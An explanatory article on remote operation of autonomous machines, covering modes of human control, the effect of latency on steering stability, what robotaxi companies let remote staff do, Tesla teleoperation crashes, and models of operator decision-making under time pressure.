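# Human-in-the-loop teleoperation: keeping human control of autonomous systems under uncertainty

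## What it means to operate an autonomous machine from a distance

Teleoperation means operating a machine from a distance. Technicians use it to handle radioactive material from behind shielding, surgeons use it to move instruments inside a patient from a console across the room, and ground crews use it to send rovers across Mars. The earliest of these machines only copied the movements of a person's hands. Many of today's carry software that perceives the surroundings, plans, and acts together with the person. That software is the autonomous partner, and the person is the operator. Engineers call this arrangement "human in the loop". Much of the difficulty arises because the operator sees only part of the scene, and sees it late, while the autonomous partner is at the scene but has to infer what the operator wants.

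### The loop between machine and operator

When someone drives a car remotely through a city, its cameras, laser scanners and other sensors measure the street. The autonomous partner uses these measurements to model where the car is, what stands or moves around it, and what will probably happen next. The mobile network cannot carry everything the sensors record, so the car compresses part of the data, mostly video, and sends that to the operator. The operator watches the video, works out what is happening and decides what to do. The operator's command, such as a turn of the wheel, travels back over the network, and the car acts on it, perhaps after the autonomous partner has checked or altered it. The sensors then record how the scene has changed, and the cycle repeats.

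Operating a car remotely adds delay or loses information at almost every stage. By the time a cyclist appears on the operator's screen, the cyclist has already moved, and keeps moving while the operator reacts and the command travels back. Latency is the time a signal takes to travel between machine and operator. One-way latency covers one direction and round-trip latency covers both, but neither includes the time the operator spends thinking. The operator also has less information than a driver in the car, and may not feel the car lean or hear a horn from behind.

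### Four modes of operation

In direct teleoperation, the operator's inputs move the machine moment by moment. A surgeon at a surgical robot moves two handles, and the instruments inside the patient follow. *Telerobotics* (Niemeyer, 2016) defines the pure form as control of the robot's motion without any automated help. For cars, the usual name is remote driving.

Remote assistance leaves the driving to the machine. Suppose a robotaxi, a taxi with no driver on board, stops where roadworks have closed its lane. It sends a request to an operator, who looks at the video and confirms that the car may pass on the other side of the road. The car still steers and brakes itself, and waits if a truck is coming the other way.

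Under supervisory control, the operator sets goals and monitors the machine, which carries them out and reports back. A Mars rover's operators send it a program for the day, and it works through the program on its own. Here the operator starts the exchange, whereas the robotaxi already had its destination and needed help with one obstacle.

In shared autonomy, also called shared control, the operator and the machine both shape the same action. For example, a person with limited hand movement might use a joystick to move an assistive robot arm towards a cup while the software turns the gripper to fit the handle. Rotation is a sensible part to automate, since *Autonomy in Physical Human-Robot Interaction* (Selvaggio, Cognetti and colleagues, 2021) cites evidence that controlling a gripper's rotation makes a task harder, and performance worse, than controlling its position. Even a user sitting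 beside the arm has the same problem as a remote operator, because the arm receives only limited information about what the user wants.

The same machine can switch between these modes. Some surgical robots can move their instruments in time with a beating heart, so that the surgeon works on what looks like a still organ. The surgeon still guides every cut, but the software also helps move the instruments, so direct teleoperation becomes shared control.

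### Where the ideas came from

In the 1940s, R. C. Goertz developed linked arms for direct teleoperation at Argonne National Laboratory. The operator moved one arm, a second arm inside the radioactive cell repeated the movement, and the operator felt any resistance the second arm met. This works well over short distances. In a 1967 IEEE Spectrum article, William Ferrell and Thomas Sheridan, engineers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, considered cases where direct teleoperation does not work well because the operator has a disability or other tasks to attend to, noise or a shortage of power spoils the signal, or the machine is very far away.

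Ferrell and Sheridan were most concerned with distance, which delays the operator's view of each movement. Operators tend to respond by making one move, waiting to see the result, and then making the next. They stay accurate, but the job takes longer roughly in proportion to the delay. For a manipulator on the Moon, the round-trip delay averages 2.6 seconds, which Ferrell and Sheridan thought might be tolerable. For Mars, they gave a minimum of 188 seconds and called it excessive. But a radio signal takes about 188 seconds to travel the 56 million kilometres of a close approach in one direction, so the round trip takes about twice as long.

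Supervisory control addresses the delay in remote operation by putting a computer at the remote site. The original diagram shows three loops. The first runs entirely at the remote site, where the computer reads its sensors and pursues a short-range goal. The second passes through the operator, who sets the goals, adjusts the machine and can still guide it by hand. The third stays at the operator's end, where another computer simulates the machine and shows a predicted result without the delay.

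The operator also saves the machine a lot of computation by dividing a task into parts. Ferrell and Sheridan described a gripper that has to move a block to a new place without hitting a wall or a second block. With ten positions in each direction, a computer that examines every combination has to search two million states. If the operator first tells it where to put the second block, the job splits into two searches of 20,000 states each. Computers are much faster now, but people still help machines in this way.

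Shared control came a few years later. *Shared Control/Autonomy*, a survey by Hagenow, Selvaggio and colleagues whose historical section Sheridan reviewed, places its first appearance in the early 1970s, during work on an "autonomous control subsystem" at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory. The survey cites *A Computer-Based Learning System for Remote Manipulator Control* (Freedy, Hull and colleagues, 1971), which describes a system where the operator at first controlled the manipulator completely while the computer observed. The computer learned conditional probabilities, roughly how likely a given action is in a given situation, and gradually took over until the operator only started and stopped actions. In a pilot experiment, it made most of the decisions after a fairly short training period. An operator in that role is much like a supervisor, so the line between shared control and supervisory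 control was unclear almost from the start.

"Shared autonomy" entered robotics nearly twenty years after that, and one of its earliest uses was for ROTEX, a small six-axis robot that the German Aerospace Center (DLR) flew on the space shuttle Columbia at the end of April 1993. According to DLR's *ROTEX (1988–1993)*, the robot assembled a truss structure, connected and disconnected a replaceable unit, and caught a floating object. Sometimes it ran preprogrammed sequences, and at other times an astronaut on board or an operator on the ground controlled it directly. The ground operator used a predictive graphic simulation to compensate for a delay of five to seven seconds, much like the loop that Ferrell and Sheridan had drawn at the operator's end. In another mode, people on the ground demonstrated a task in simulation, and the robot later carried it out using its own sensors. *SpaceLab D2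 on board Space Shuttle Orbiter 'Columbia' (1993)* describes how computers on the ground controlled the catch, the best-known result, without an operator and with up to seven seconds between the image and the robot's response.

Researchers have never agreed on what "shared control" and "shared autonomy" mean. For Hirzinger (1993), in *ROTEX*, "shared autonomy" meant local feedback from the robot's sensors, which is closer to Ferrell and Sheridan's remote loop than to two parties steering together. Early writers classed shared control as a kind of supervisory control, but Backes's *Supervised Autonomous Control, Shared Control, and Teleoperation for Space Servicing* presented the three approaches in its title as separate modes of one system at the Jet Propulsion Laboratory. In 2021, Selvaggio and colleagues proposed that in shared control the human tunes how much the machine does, while in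 shared autonomy the machine adjusts this itself. The distinction is useful, but the later survey Selvaggio wrote with Hagenow goes back to using the terms interchangeably. It is therefore safer to check what the human and the machine each do in a given system than to rely on its label.

The field has meanwhile moved far away from space applications. Hagenow and colleagues sorted 195 papers from 2020 to 2024 by application and found that 49 concerned assistive robots and 8 concerned space.

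### Four things to be uncertain about

In every mode, the operator or the machine has to act on uncertain information. The surroundings may be unclear, as when a dark patch on the road could be a shadow or a hole. The operator's goal may also be unclear, since a push on the joystick could be aimed at a cup or the glass beside it. The operator's reliability is uncertain too, because a person who steered well an hour ago may now be tired or hurried. The
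 link adds further uncertainty because a picture may be older than it looks and a command may arrive late or never.

These are easy to confuse. Suppose the remotely driven car swerves left because the operator has turned the wheel. The same wheel movement could have four causes, each needing a different response. If the operator has a new goal, such as taking a side street, the car should make the turn. If the operator's hand slipped, the car should damp the movement. If the operator is reacting to a delayed picture of a cyclist who passed a second ago, the car should disregard the command. If the operator has recognised something in the video that the software missed, such as a cable hanging across the lane, the car should slow down at once.

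The autonomous partner cannot determine which case it is in, so it has to use probabilities. A probability is a number from 0 to 1, or from 0 to 100 percent, that expresses how strongly to expect something given what one knows. It is easiest to picture as a count. For example, a made-up record might list 100 earlier swerves with known causes, including some in which the operator straightened the wheel within half a second.

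| Cause of the swerve | What was uncertain | Out of 100 swerves | Wheel straight again within half a second |
|---|---|---|---|
| New goal | The operator's goal | 40 | 4 |
| Slip | The operator's reliability | 30 | 27 |
| Reaction to an old picture | The link | 20 | 10 |
| Hazard only the operator recognised | The world | 10 | 2 |

At the instant of the swerve, a new goal is the most likely explanation, at 40 percent. The autonomous partner's belief is the full set of these probabilities. Half a second later the wheel is straight again. Only 43 of the 100 earlier swerves fit that observation, and 27 of those were slips, so the probability of a slip rises from 30 to 63 percent, while that of a new goal falls from 40 to 9 percent. Updating a belief means keeping the cases that fit the new evidence and counting again. Selvaggio and colleagues describe an assistive robot that does this repeatedly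 to infer its user's goal and adjusts how much it helps according to how uncertain it still is.

The swerve was probably a slip, but the car should still slow down if hitting a hazard would be costly enough. The expected cost of a choice is its average cost, found by multiplying each possible cost by its probability and adding the results. Suppose slowing down costs 2 units in lost time and always avoids any hazard, while driving on costs 200 units if there is a hazard and nothing otherwise. A hazard accounts for 2 of the remaining 43 cases, just under 5 percent, so driving on has an expected cost of about 9 units. The car should therefore slow down unless hitting the hazard would cost less than about 43 units. Ferrell and Sheridan used a simpler version of this idea when they assigned a cost to each move of their gripper, so if pushing a block is risky enough, the lowest-cost plan is to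 carry it first.

No real system has such a neat record to count from, and causes can combine, as when a tired operator reacts to an outdated image. It is worse if the software allows for too few explanations. If it can explain the operator's actions only by different goals, it must treat every slip as evidence that the operator wants to go somewhere else, and more data of the same kind will not correct that error.

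### Why a human in the loop may not be in control

An operator can be part of this loop and still have little influence on what happens. To control the outcome, the operator needs information about the situation, enough time to use it, and a way to act that can still change the result.

An experiment reported by Ferrell and Sheridan shows how much operators value the information. Their colleague S. G. McCandlish had people move a simulated block with a simulated gripper, and after many hours of practice let them hand parts of the job to automatic routines. The display went dark while a routine ran, but operators could turn it back on. When program bugs made a routine unreliable, they often did this to check that the system was still working. Ferrell and Sheridan also noted that a reliable machine can send its operator very little, but that considerable communication may be necessary once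 something goes wrong. A link designed only for normal operation may therefore give the operator too little information when a fault begins.

Remote operators are often shorter of time than of information. Sheridan, Fischhoff and colleagues (1983) wrote in *Supervisory Control Systems* that supervisory control requires people to absorb large amounts of information quickly and draw fairly complex inferences from it, in jobs where a decision can have very serious consequences. An operator who receives a perfect picture two seconds before a collision may need both seconds to understand it, leaving no time to act.

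A remote operator also needs controls that match the danger. An assistant who can only approve or reject a route cannot brake, so if a robotaxi is already rolling towards a pedestrian, the assistant can see the accident coming but cannot prevent it. Even a brake pedal would not always be enough. If a command takes half a second to reach the car, only the autonomous system can brake in the last half second before an impact, however alert the assistant is. Philosophers defend a more demanding standard, "meaningful human control", which also concerns who can answer for the result.

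## Choosing what the remote human controls

A designer must first decide what kind of commands the operator can send. If a robotaxi stops at roadworks, the operator could steer it past the cones by hand, draw a path for it to follow, send it a new waypoint so that it finds another route, or tell it whether the lane is closed. The best option depends on signal delay, which impairs manual steering most, and on how much data the link can carry, how quickly the scene changes, and whether the machine can stop safely if the operator responds late.

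### Why delay makes steering unstable

When a remotely driven car drifts left, the operator steers right. Because the video is delayed, the screen still shows the car on the left after it has crossed the middle of the lane, so the operator keeps steering right. By the time the screen shows the car crossing the middle, the car is well over to the right, and the operator then overcorrects to the left.

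The crossover model, which the engineer Duane McRuer and his colleagues developed from studies of pilots, quantifies this. They found that people adapt their steering to the machine, so that person and machine together behave in much the same way across many vehicles. After a short delay, the combined system reduces an error at a rate proportional to the error's size. The crossover frequency is the ratio of that rate to the error. At a crossover frequency of 3 radians per second, the initial rate of correction would remove the error in a third of a second if it stayed constant.

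The model treats the drift as a repeating swing, with 360° to a full cycle. A correction that lags by half a cycle, or 180°, pushes the car further off course. Steering uses up 90° of this even without any delay, because the car's position changes only gradually after the wheel turns. The phase margin is what remains after the delay has taken its share:

phase margin = 90° − crossover frequency × delay

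The product is in radians, and one radian is about 57°. The swings die away if the margin is positive and grow if it is negative.

Suppose an operator works at 3 radians per second and takes 0.3 seconds to see an error and respond. The resulting phase lag is 0.9 radians, or about 52°, which leaves a phase margin of about 38°. A network that takes 150 milliseconds in each direction adds another 0.3 seconds, which raises the lag to 1.8 radians, or about 103°. The margin falls to about −13°, so the car will swing wider and wider if the operator steers exactly as they would from inside it.

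The operator can restore the margin to 38° by reacting more gently, at 1.5 radians per second, but each error then lasts about twice as long. The model assumes that the operator responds only to the current error, while real drivers look ahead and begin turning before a bend. They can probably cope with more delay on a clear road than the model predicts, though looking ahead helps little when a tyre slips.

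The alternative to continuous correction is to make one move at a time and wait for its result, as Ferrell and Sheridan's operators did. With this strategy, known as move-and-wait, the swings cannot build up because the operator sends no new correction until the last one has taken effect. However, the task takes longer. Ten one-second moves take 13 seconds if the operator waits 0.3 seconds after each, and 36 seconds with the Moon's 2.6-second round trip. The machine must also stay put during each wait, so the strategy suits a gripper on a bench but not a car in traffic.

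### How far the car travels in the meantime

For a moving vehicle, it helps to convert delay into distance by multiplying it by the speed.

| Speed | Distance in 0.3 s | Distance in 0.5 s | Distance in 3 s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 mph | 0.3 m | 0.4 m | 2.7 m |
| 10 mph | 1.3 m | 2.2 m | 13 m |
| 35 mph | 4.7 m | 7.8 m | 47 m |

At 35 mph, a car travels 7.8 metres, nearly two car lengths, during a round-trip delay of half a second. If the operator then takes a second to react, the car covers about 23 metres in total before it starts to brake, compared with under 7 metres at 10 mph and 1.3 metres at 2 mph. Slowing down is therefore the simplest way to make remote driving more tolerant of delay, but it only helps where a slow car is safe.

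A predictive display, like the one the ROTEX ground operators used, makes up for some of this distance by showing where the machine should be now. The computer calculates that position from the commands the operator has sent, but it has no comparable information about what a cyclist is about to do.

### Matching the command to the task

Direct teleoperation suits tasks that need the operator's moment-to-moment skill and have a short, steady link, such as surgery performed from across the room. Direct teleoperation needs live video throughout, because if the picture freezes for even a second, the operator is controlling the robot without seeing what it is doing.

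Sending a path requires much less of the network link. The operator sends a handful of points once, and the autonomous partner brakes and makes small corrections on board, without network delay. This takes the operator out of the fast control loop that the crossover model describes. The path can still go out of date, for example if a van parks across it, so the autonomous partner must recheck it before and during the move.

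Operators can work with the longest delays when they control only the goals. A Mars rover's operators can send a day's program because the ground ahead rarely changes while the signal travels. But the rover then has to find its own way, and its operators learn about a bad choice only afterwards.

Having the remote human answer the system's questions can require the least data of all, sometimes just one clear picture sent to the human and a "yes" sent back. But this works only if the system detects that it has a problem and requests help with the right thing, so it fails when, for example, a car misclassifies a flooded street as merely wet and doesn't request help.

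### What seven companies allow

In February 2026, US Senator Edward Markey asked seven companies that develop driverless vehicles what their remote staff can do. Aurora, which runs driverless trucks, does not let remote staff drive them. Interiano (2026) wrote in *Aurora's Responses to Request for Information* that staff can offer only information and advice, and that the truck acts on a suggestion only if it can find a safe way to do so. May Mobility wrote in its own letter that its operators approve or suggest driving choices, which the vehicle can reject, adjust or delay. Zoox and Waymo also let operators suggest a path, which the vehicle can refuse.

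Tesla gives its remote operators more control. According to Tesla's letter, they normally give advice, change the car's path or send single commands, such as a short nudge forwards or backwards. As a last resort, they can drive the car directly. They can take control only at 2 mph or less, and the software then caps the speed at 10 mph. Tesla says this lets an operator quickly move a car out of a bad position without waiting for emergency services or Tesla's own staff to reach it.

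Waymo told Markey that it has never used remote driving, but it has built a tool that comes close. If a car has stopped in the lane next to the shoulder of a high-speed road, a specially trained operator can prompt it to creep forward at 2 mph, at fixed steering angles, until it is out of the lane. As of February 2026, Waymo had used this tool only in training. The prompt is hard to call "advice" in the ordinary sense, since the operator decides that the car should move and roughly where. But the restrictions matter more than the name, because the fixed steering angles and low speed give the operator little opportunity to produce the growing swings that the crossover model describes.

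The next table combines the letters with figures that the companies later gave Senator Edward J. Markey's staff, which appear in his office's *Remote Back Seat Operators*.

| Company | What the operator can do | One-way latency |
|---|---|---|
| Tesla | Advise, change the path, nudge; drive directly as a last resort | Not given |
| Waymo | Answer questions, suggest paths; unused 2 mph tool | Median 150 ms from US centres, 250 ms from abroad |
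| Zoox | Assess the scene, suggest paths | 333 ms at worst |
| Aurora | Give information and advice | Not given |
| May Mobility | Approve or suggest driving choices | 100–140 ms, 500 ms at worst |
| Motional | Approve the vehicle's plan or suggest another path | 300 ms to the operator, 80 ms back |
| Nuro | Give limited, structured input | 200 ms |

Tesla is the only one of the seven that allows ordinary remote driving, the mode most sensitive to latency, and it gave no latency figure.

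### What the latency figures leave out

Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) also reports these medians and compares them to the blink of an eye. They cover only one direction. If the return trip takes as long, the round trip is about 300 milliseconds from the US and 500 from abroad. A median also doesn't show how slow the slower half of the messages are. May Mobility's worst-case latency is at least three and a half times its usual latency, and a remote driver would have to handle those longest delays safely.

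Waymo and Markey's office disagree about whether overseas operators are a problem. Waymo argued that physical distance matters much less than network distance, and pointed out that its US centres are more than 1,000 miles apart but have the same latency. The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey replied that the median latency overseas is two-thirds higher. Both can be right, because light takes only about 8 milliseconds to travel 1,000 miles through optical fibre, too little to notice here, but roughly 60 milliseconds to cross the Pacific from the Philippines. Distance could explain more than half of the extra 100 milliseconds overseas.

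For remote assistance, though, the larger omission is the time the operator takes to answer. Waymo defines latency as the time needed to transmit information, which excludes the time to assign the request to someone and for that person to look at the scene and reply. With these steps included, Waymo's average is "a matter of seconds". A car at 35 mph travels 47 metres in three seconds. The choice between 150 and 250 milliseconds makes very little difference to advice that takes seconds to arrive.

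This weakens the office's suggestion that May Mobility's worst-case latency may be too long for useful guidance in a dangerous situation. The office cites a 2019 paper by Stefan Neumeier and colleagues as evidence that as little as 300 milliseconds of latency can make remote driving dangerous, but it acknowledges that nobody has established a threshold for remote assistance. If a human needs several seconds to understand a street, no network is fast enough to let that person help avoid an imminent collision. Waymo says it doesn't design its requests for this purpose and leaves collision avoidance to the car. It would be more informative to know how long the slowest answers take and what the cars do while they wait, but none of the published letters gives those times.

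### Stopping as a fallback

Meanwhile, the vehicles' behaviour depends on the minimal risk condition, a safe stopped state that they can reach without help. If an operator does not respond, Aurora's truck is supposed to make a safe manoeuvre, such as pulling off the freeway. Motional's car moves to or stays in a safe position and comes to a controlled stop. Waymo says its cars can keep driving without a connection until they find an appropriate place to pull over.

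With a fallback like this, a late answer may only delay the trip. The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey objects that a car that has to stop when it loses contact still depends on its operators, and that the companies assume the car can get off the road without guidance. The first objection is weaker, since a car may need help to finish a trip but not to stay safe. Motional, for example, says it stops its cars partly to keep track of what the fleet is doing. The second objection is more serious. Waymo built its 2 mph tool for cars that have stopped in a lane of a high-speed road, so it expects that a car could sometimes stop somewhere it should not stay.

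Whether stopping is safe also depends on the machine. A rover can usually stand still for days. A multirotor drone can hover only until its battery runs low, and a fixed-wing aircraft cannot stop in flight at all. A surgical robot can freeze its instruments, but if the patient is bleeding, someone in the room has to take over quickly. The less safely a machine can stop, the more autonomy it needs, or the more reliable its link to the operator has to be.

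### Three crashes under remote control

Tesla has reported three crashes to NHTSA, the US road safety regulator, that happened while an operator was moving one of its robotaxis. Tesla withheld its crash descriptions as confidential until May 2026, when it released them for all 17 crashes recorded up to then, according to *Tesla reveals two Robotaxi crashes involving teleoperators*.

The first happened in Austin in July 2025. The car would not move forward, and the safety monitor, an employee on board, asked for help. A remote operator took over, gradually sped up, turned left, and drove over the kerb into a metal fence at 8 mph. *Tesla Reveals New Details About Robotaxi Crashes*, which draws on Tesla's filing, reports that the monitor had "minor" injuries and did not go to hospital. Electrek's list of the filings links the hospital visit to a different crash that month, in which an SUV hit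 a robotaxi from behind at 2 mph and no remote driver was involved.

In January 2026, also in Austin, a safety monitor asked for help with navigation. According to NHTSA's *Report 13781-14043* (2026), an operator took control while the car was stationary, drove straight ahead and hit a temporary barricade at a construction site at about 9 mph. The collision scraped the car's front left wing and tyre. There were no passengers, and Tesla reported no injuries.

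The third crash happened in Houston in May 2026, when a car needed help to leave a dead-end street. According to Tesla's description, quoted in Electrek's *Tesla remote operator crashed a ‘Robotaxi’ in Houston, NHTSA data shows*, the car went onto a grassy slope and struck "a hidden tree stump" as the operator tried to recover it. The car was moving at 2 mph, and nobody was hurt.

Tesla wrote all of these descriptions, and NHTSA's *Standing General Order 2021-01 Incident Report* warns that such data may be incomplete or unverified. The text of the January report, for example, describes a remote driver, but the driver-type field reads "None" and another field lists the automated system as engaged. The Houston report is the first in which Tesla entered remote operation as the driver type. A researcher who searched only the coded fields would therefore find one remote-driving crash instead of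 three.

We also can't calculate a crash rate from the three crashes, because Tesla has not disclosed how often its operators drive. Successful rescues do not produce crash reports, so Electrek's observation that every remote intervention in a crash report ended in a collision would hold even if operators crashed once in ten thousand attempts. It is also unclear whether delay caused the crashes. A car at 9 mph travels about two metres in half a second, which is enough to turn a near miss into a scrape, but an operator who misjudged the car's width on a screen could have caused the same damage without any delay.

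### What a speed cap does and does not prevent

All three impacts happened at speeds that the 10 mph cap allows, but the cap's main benefit is to limit the harm from a collision. A car's kinetic energy rises with the square of its speed, so a car at 10 mph has about a twelfth of the energy it has at 35 mph. At 2 mph, it has a twenty-fifth of the energy it has at 10 mph. Lower speed also gives the operator more time to see an obstacle and react.

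But a speed cap does not prevent a collision if the operator never sees the obstacle. The Houston car hit the stump at 2 mph, the highest speed at which a Tesla operator may take over. Tesla's Actually Smart Summon feature also moves cars at low speed, using software to steer a parked car to its owner. NHTSA closed its investigation of the feature in April 2026, and its *ODI Resume* (2026) listed 97 crashes and no injuries in an estimated 2.6 million vehicles. The comparison is loose, because parking areas differ from streets and software makes different mistakes from a remote driver, but it suggests that low speed can keep collisions minor while still leaving many of them.

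Whether a collision is minor also depends on what the car hits. A slow car can still knock down a small child or trap someone against a wall. Driving slowly is also dangerous where other traffic is fast. A car at 2 mph takes about 11 seconds to cover ten metres, and in that time a truck at 60 mph travels almost 300 metres.

A second safeguard would be to let the autonomous software brake for obstacles while the operator steers. Tesla's letter lists conditions on direct control, including a stationary start, limits on speed and acceleration, and checks on the connection and the car's systems. It does not mention a check for obstacles, although the list may not be complete. Automatic braking might have prevented the fence and barricade crashes if the sensors could detect both objects. It would probably have helped less with a stump hidden in grass, and it could stop the car unnecessarily if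 the operator had taken over because the software falsely detected an obstacle.

### Advice also steers the car

The companies that let remote operators only advise the car argue that this keeps the autonomous system in charge. The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey counters that operators who advise still have considerable power over what the car does. It cites a Waymo car in Austin that illegally passed a stopped school bus after an operator gave it incorrect information.

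I think what the remote human should control depends on whether the car can check the human's advice. In an example from Waymo, an operator suggests a route, but the car waits because it has detected a cyclist about to enter that route. The car's sensors measure where the cyclist is, so it can correct for an operator whose picture is out of date. Zoox relies on the same ability when it says its robotaxi would not act on guidance that conflicts with reality.

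An answer about what something means is harder for the car to check. Suppose a car requests help because it cannot determine whether a police officer is waving it through or telling it to stop. It then has little basis for rejecting a wrong answer. If the operator says "go" and the road ahead is clear, the car's safety checks may all pass, so that one word may affect the outcome more than steering would. Letting the car reject advice therefore protects against stale or physically dangerous suggestions much better than against a misunderstanding.

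Advising a car remotely has an advantage over driving it remotely, because the car can brake on its own, without waiting for the network, if the operator's suggestion is wrong. A mistaken steering command may go straight to the wheels. A designer can reduce the remaining risk by asking the operator narrow questions, showing what the car intends to do with the answer, and keeping the car stopped when a wrong "yes" could have serious consequences.

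### When the autonomy makes the mistake

The errors discussed so far have mostly been the operator's. Giving the autonomous partner more of the task makes sense only if the operator can deal with its errors too. Lin, Unni Krishnan and Li (2023) tested this with a remote robot arm in *The Impacts of Unreliable Autonomy in Human-Robot Collaboration*. Thirteen people watched the arm through cameras and sorted three coloured objects into matching boxes, in six steps of picking up and putting down.

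The operators tried three kinds of control. Under manual control, they guided the arm throughout with a hand-held controller. Under shared control, they moved the arm close to an object and pressed a button, and the software did the precise grasping or placing. The software inferred which object they wanted based on where they were looking and how close the gripper was. Under supervisory control, the software carried out the whole sequence, and the operators confirmed or corrected its actions.

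When the software made no errors, supervisory control was fastest, at 44 seconds on average, versus 83 for shared control and 116 for manual. People also found it far less work, and 12 of the 13 preferred it. But they paid less attention, looking at the relevant parts of the screen 48 percent of the time, compared with 63 percent under shared control.

Lin and colleagues then made the software err in one, two or three of the six steps. It chose the wrong object or box, missed its grasp, or put an object down in the wrong spot. The person had to catch the error before the step finished. Of 78 trials with each method, 5 failed under shared control and 7 under supervisory control. This difference is too small to show that either method was safer, but some participants said shared control kept them more engaged and made errors easier to catch.

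Preferences shifted more clearly. Twelve of the 13 still wanted supervisory control if errors were occasional, but if errors were frequent, five wanted it and five preferred to control everything manually. Twelve were also more willing to use the autonomy if it fumbled a grasp than if it went for the wrong object, because a fumble took less effort to correct.

The experiment was small and did not vary the network delay. Most participants were experienced video game players, and participants faced no penalty for taking their time. Each step of the supervised task took about seven seconds, so half a second of latency would have left most of that time for noticing a mistake, while a signal's round trip to Mars would have left none. Lin and colleagues recommend making correction easy, for instance by letting the operator identify the objects' colours beforehand and by adding a control for small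 movements, so that an operator who sees the gripper slightly out of place can shift it without taking over the whole arm.

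## Finding out why operators' decisions vary under pressure

The operators in Lin and colleagues' experiment caught most of the software's errors, but 12 of the 156 trials still failed. To prevent such failures, designers need to know why operators sometimes miss errors they usually catch. Allowing more time helps an operator who was rushed, but not one who has forgotten which button opens the gripper. If an operator departs from her usual choice because she has seen something new, she may not be making an error.

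### Seven sources of variability

Decisions vary between operators and within one operator over time. The table lists the main sources of this variation, how each affects a decision, and what an observer might see.

| Source | How it affects the decision | Observable sign |
|---|---|---|
| Time pressure | The operator acts on less evidence | Answers are faster and less accurate, and improve with a longer deadline |
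| Workload, fatigue and stress | Other tasks, tiredness or worry take attention from the scene | Performance changes when someone adds a task, or late in a shift |
| Skill | An experienced operator recognises familiar patterns | Common cases get fast, accurate answers, but strange ones do not |
| Attitude to risk | Operators weigh a collision against a delay differently | One operator regularly stops where another proceeds, even with plenty of time |
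| Mistaken picture | The operator has a wrong idea of the scene or of how the machine responds | The same confident error recurs until someone corrects the idea |
| Slips | The hand or the interface produces a command the operator did not intend | The error is brief, and the operator often reverses it at once |
| Stable differences between people | Abilities and habits differ | The same people do better or worse in session after session |

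The sources of variation overlap, since a cautious attitude can be a stable difference between people, and several sources can lead to the same action. Suppose an operator wrongly presses "yes" to let a robotaxi pass a delivery van. She may have only glanced at the video because other cars were waiting, misjudged the gap, or meant to press "no". An assessor cannot tell which from one answer, so they have to look at many decisions or change the conditions and see what happens.

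Differences in attitude to risk can look like errors even when two operators see the same thing. In the earlier example of the swerving car, the loss was 2 units for slowing down and 200 for hitting a hazard, so slowing down was worthwhile if the chance of a hazard was above 1 percent. An operator who puts the loss from hitting a hazard at 50 units would slow down only above 4 percent. If the chance is 2 percent, these two operators will disagree every time, even with clearer video.

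Slips are easy to confuse with lapses of memory. *Customized Handling of Unintended Interface Operation in Assistive Robots*, by Gopinath, Nejati Javaremi and Argall, distinguishes the two for a sip-and-puff interface, which lets people with severe motor impairments control a machine by sucking or blowing on a tube. Hard and soft puffs send different commands. A user might puff softly because she misremembers what a soft puff does, or because she tried to puff hard and couldn't. The robot receives the same signal in both cases, but only the user who misremembered needs to relearn the controls.

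Simple tests can reveal some differences between operators. In *Exploring Cognitive Load Dynamics in Human Machine Interaction* (2024), people who made more errors on a spatial orientation test were more likely to fail at teleoperation in two of the experiment's conditions. The effect of fatigue is less clear. The participants in *From Canada to Japan* (2025), who operated robots over a long distance, rated the mental demand about 15 percent higher in their second session. Tiredness might explain the increase, but so might chance, because their overall workload was low and no other aspect of it changed significantly. Long, uneventful monitoring also makes operators complacent, and they lose track of the situation.

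### How time pressure trades accuracy for speed

An operator may have to decide from shaky video whether a lane is open or closed. Each moment of looking gives a small, unreliable hint. The drift-diffusion model, which Roger Ratcliff applied to memory decisions in 1978, treats the decision as a running total of these hints. The total starts at zero, rises with hints that the lane is open and falls with hints that it is closed. The operator answers "open" when the total reaches a threshold *a*, and "closed" when it reaches −*a*.

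The drift *v* is the average speed at which the total moves towards the correct answer, so clear video gives a high drift. The noise *s* is the size of the random movements around that average. If both stay constant, then:

accuracy = 1 / (1 + exp(−2*av*/*s*²))

mean decision time = (*a*/*v*) × tanh(*av*/*s*²)

Here exp is the exponential function, and tanh rises from 0 towards 1 as its input grows. In the table, *v* and *s* are both 1 and only the threshold changes.

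| Threshold *a* | Accuracy | Mean decision time |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 73% | 0.23 s |
| 1.0 | 88% | 0.76 s |
| 1.5 | 95% | 1.36 s |
| 2.0 | 98% | 1.93 s |

An operator under time pressure lowers the threshold. Lowering it from 1.5 to 0.5 saves 1.13 seconds but raises the error rate from 5 to 27 percent. Extra time helps less at higher thresholds, since raising the threshold from 1.5 to 2.0 adds over half a second and reduces the error rate by only three percentage points.

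With these numbers, the higher threshold is worth the slower decision if a mistake is worse than about five seconds of delay. A wrong answer to a stopped robotaxi can easily be worse than that, so the operator should take the extra second. But a car at 35 mph covers almost 18 metres in 1.13 seconds, and if an obstacle is closer than that, a correct answer comes too late.

The formulas cover only the time spent weighing evidence. The operator also needs time to take in the picture and press a button, which researchers call non-decision time. If this is 0.3 seconds, the total times for thresholds of 0.5 and 1.5 are 0.53 and 1.66 seconds, and network latency adds to both.

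The model also helps distinguish haste from a poor view. If the threshold stays at 1.5 but bad video halves the drift, accuracy falls to 82 percent and decision time rises to 1.9 seconds. So an operator who becomes faster and less accurate has probably lowered the threshold, while one who becomes slower and less accurate is probably getting poorer evidence or finding it harder to use. Accuracy alone would not distinguish these cases. The noisy-rational model, in which people choose better actions more often but not always, cannot distinguish them either, because it does not represent decision time.

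The model describes quick choices between two options, with evidence arriving at a steady rate. But in real scenes, a cyclist may appear halfway through the decision, or the operator may accept less and less evidence as a deadline approaches. Steering is also not a single choice. The formulas are therefore better for explaining a pattern in the data than for predicting how many seconds a particular operator needs to decide.

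### What delay does to operators

Delay leaves operators with older evidence, so they should tend to become both slower and less accurate. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025) found this pattern in *The Effects of Communication Delay on Human Performance and Neurocognitive Responses*, an experiment with ten people whose average age was 23. Participants used a joystick to drive a simulated robot along a route as quickly and accurately as possible, while the researchers delayed their commands by 0 to 500 milliseconds in steps of 100.

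Participants slowed down as the delay grew but still strayed further from the path. Leaving aside differences between participants, delay accounted for 67 percent of the variation in speed and 81 percent of the variation in path error. In comparisons between consecutive delays, both measures first worsened significantly between 200 and 300 milliseconds.

Chen and colleagues also suggest that people slow down no further once the delay reaches about 400 milliseconds, because speeds at 400 and 500 milliseconds did not differ significantly. The evidence for this is weak, because their best estimate of the drop in speed between those two delays was still more than half the drop between 200 and 300 milliseconds, and ten participants are too few to show that there was no drop. Participants had practised only without delay, and Chen and colleagues do not report the order of the conditions, so practice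 or fatigue could account for some of the effect.

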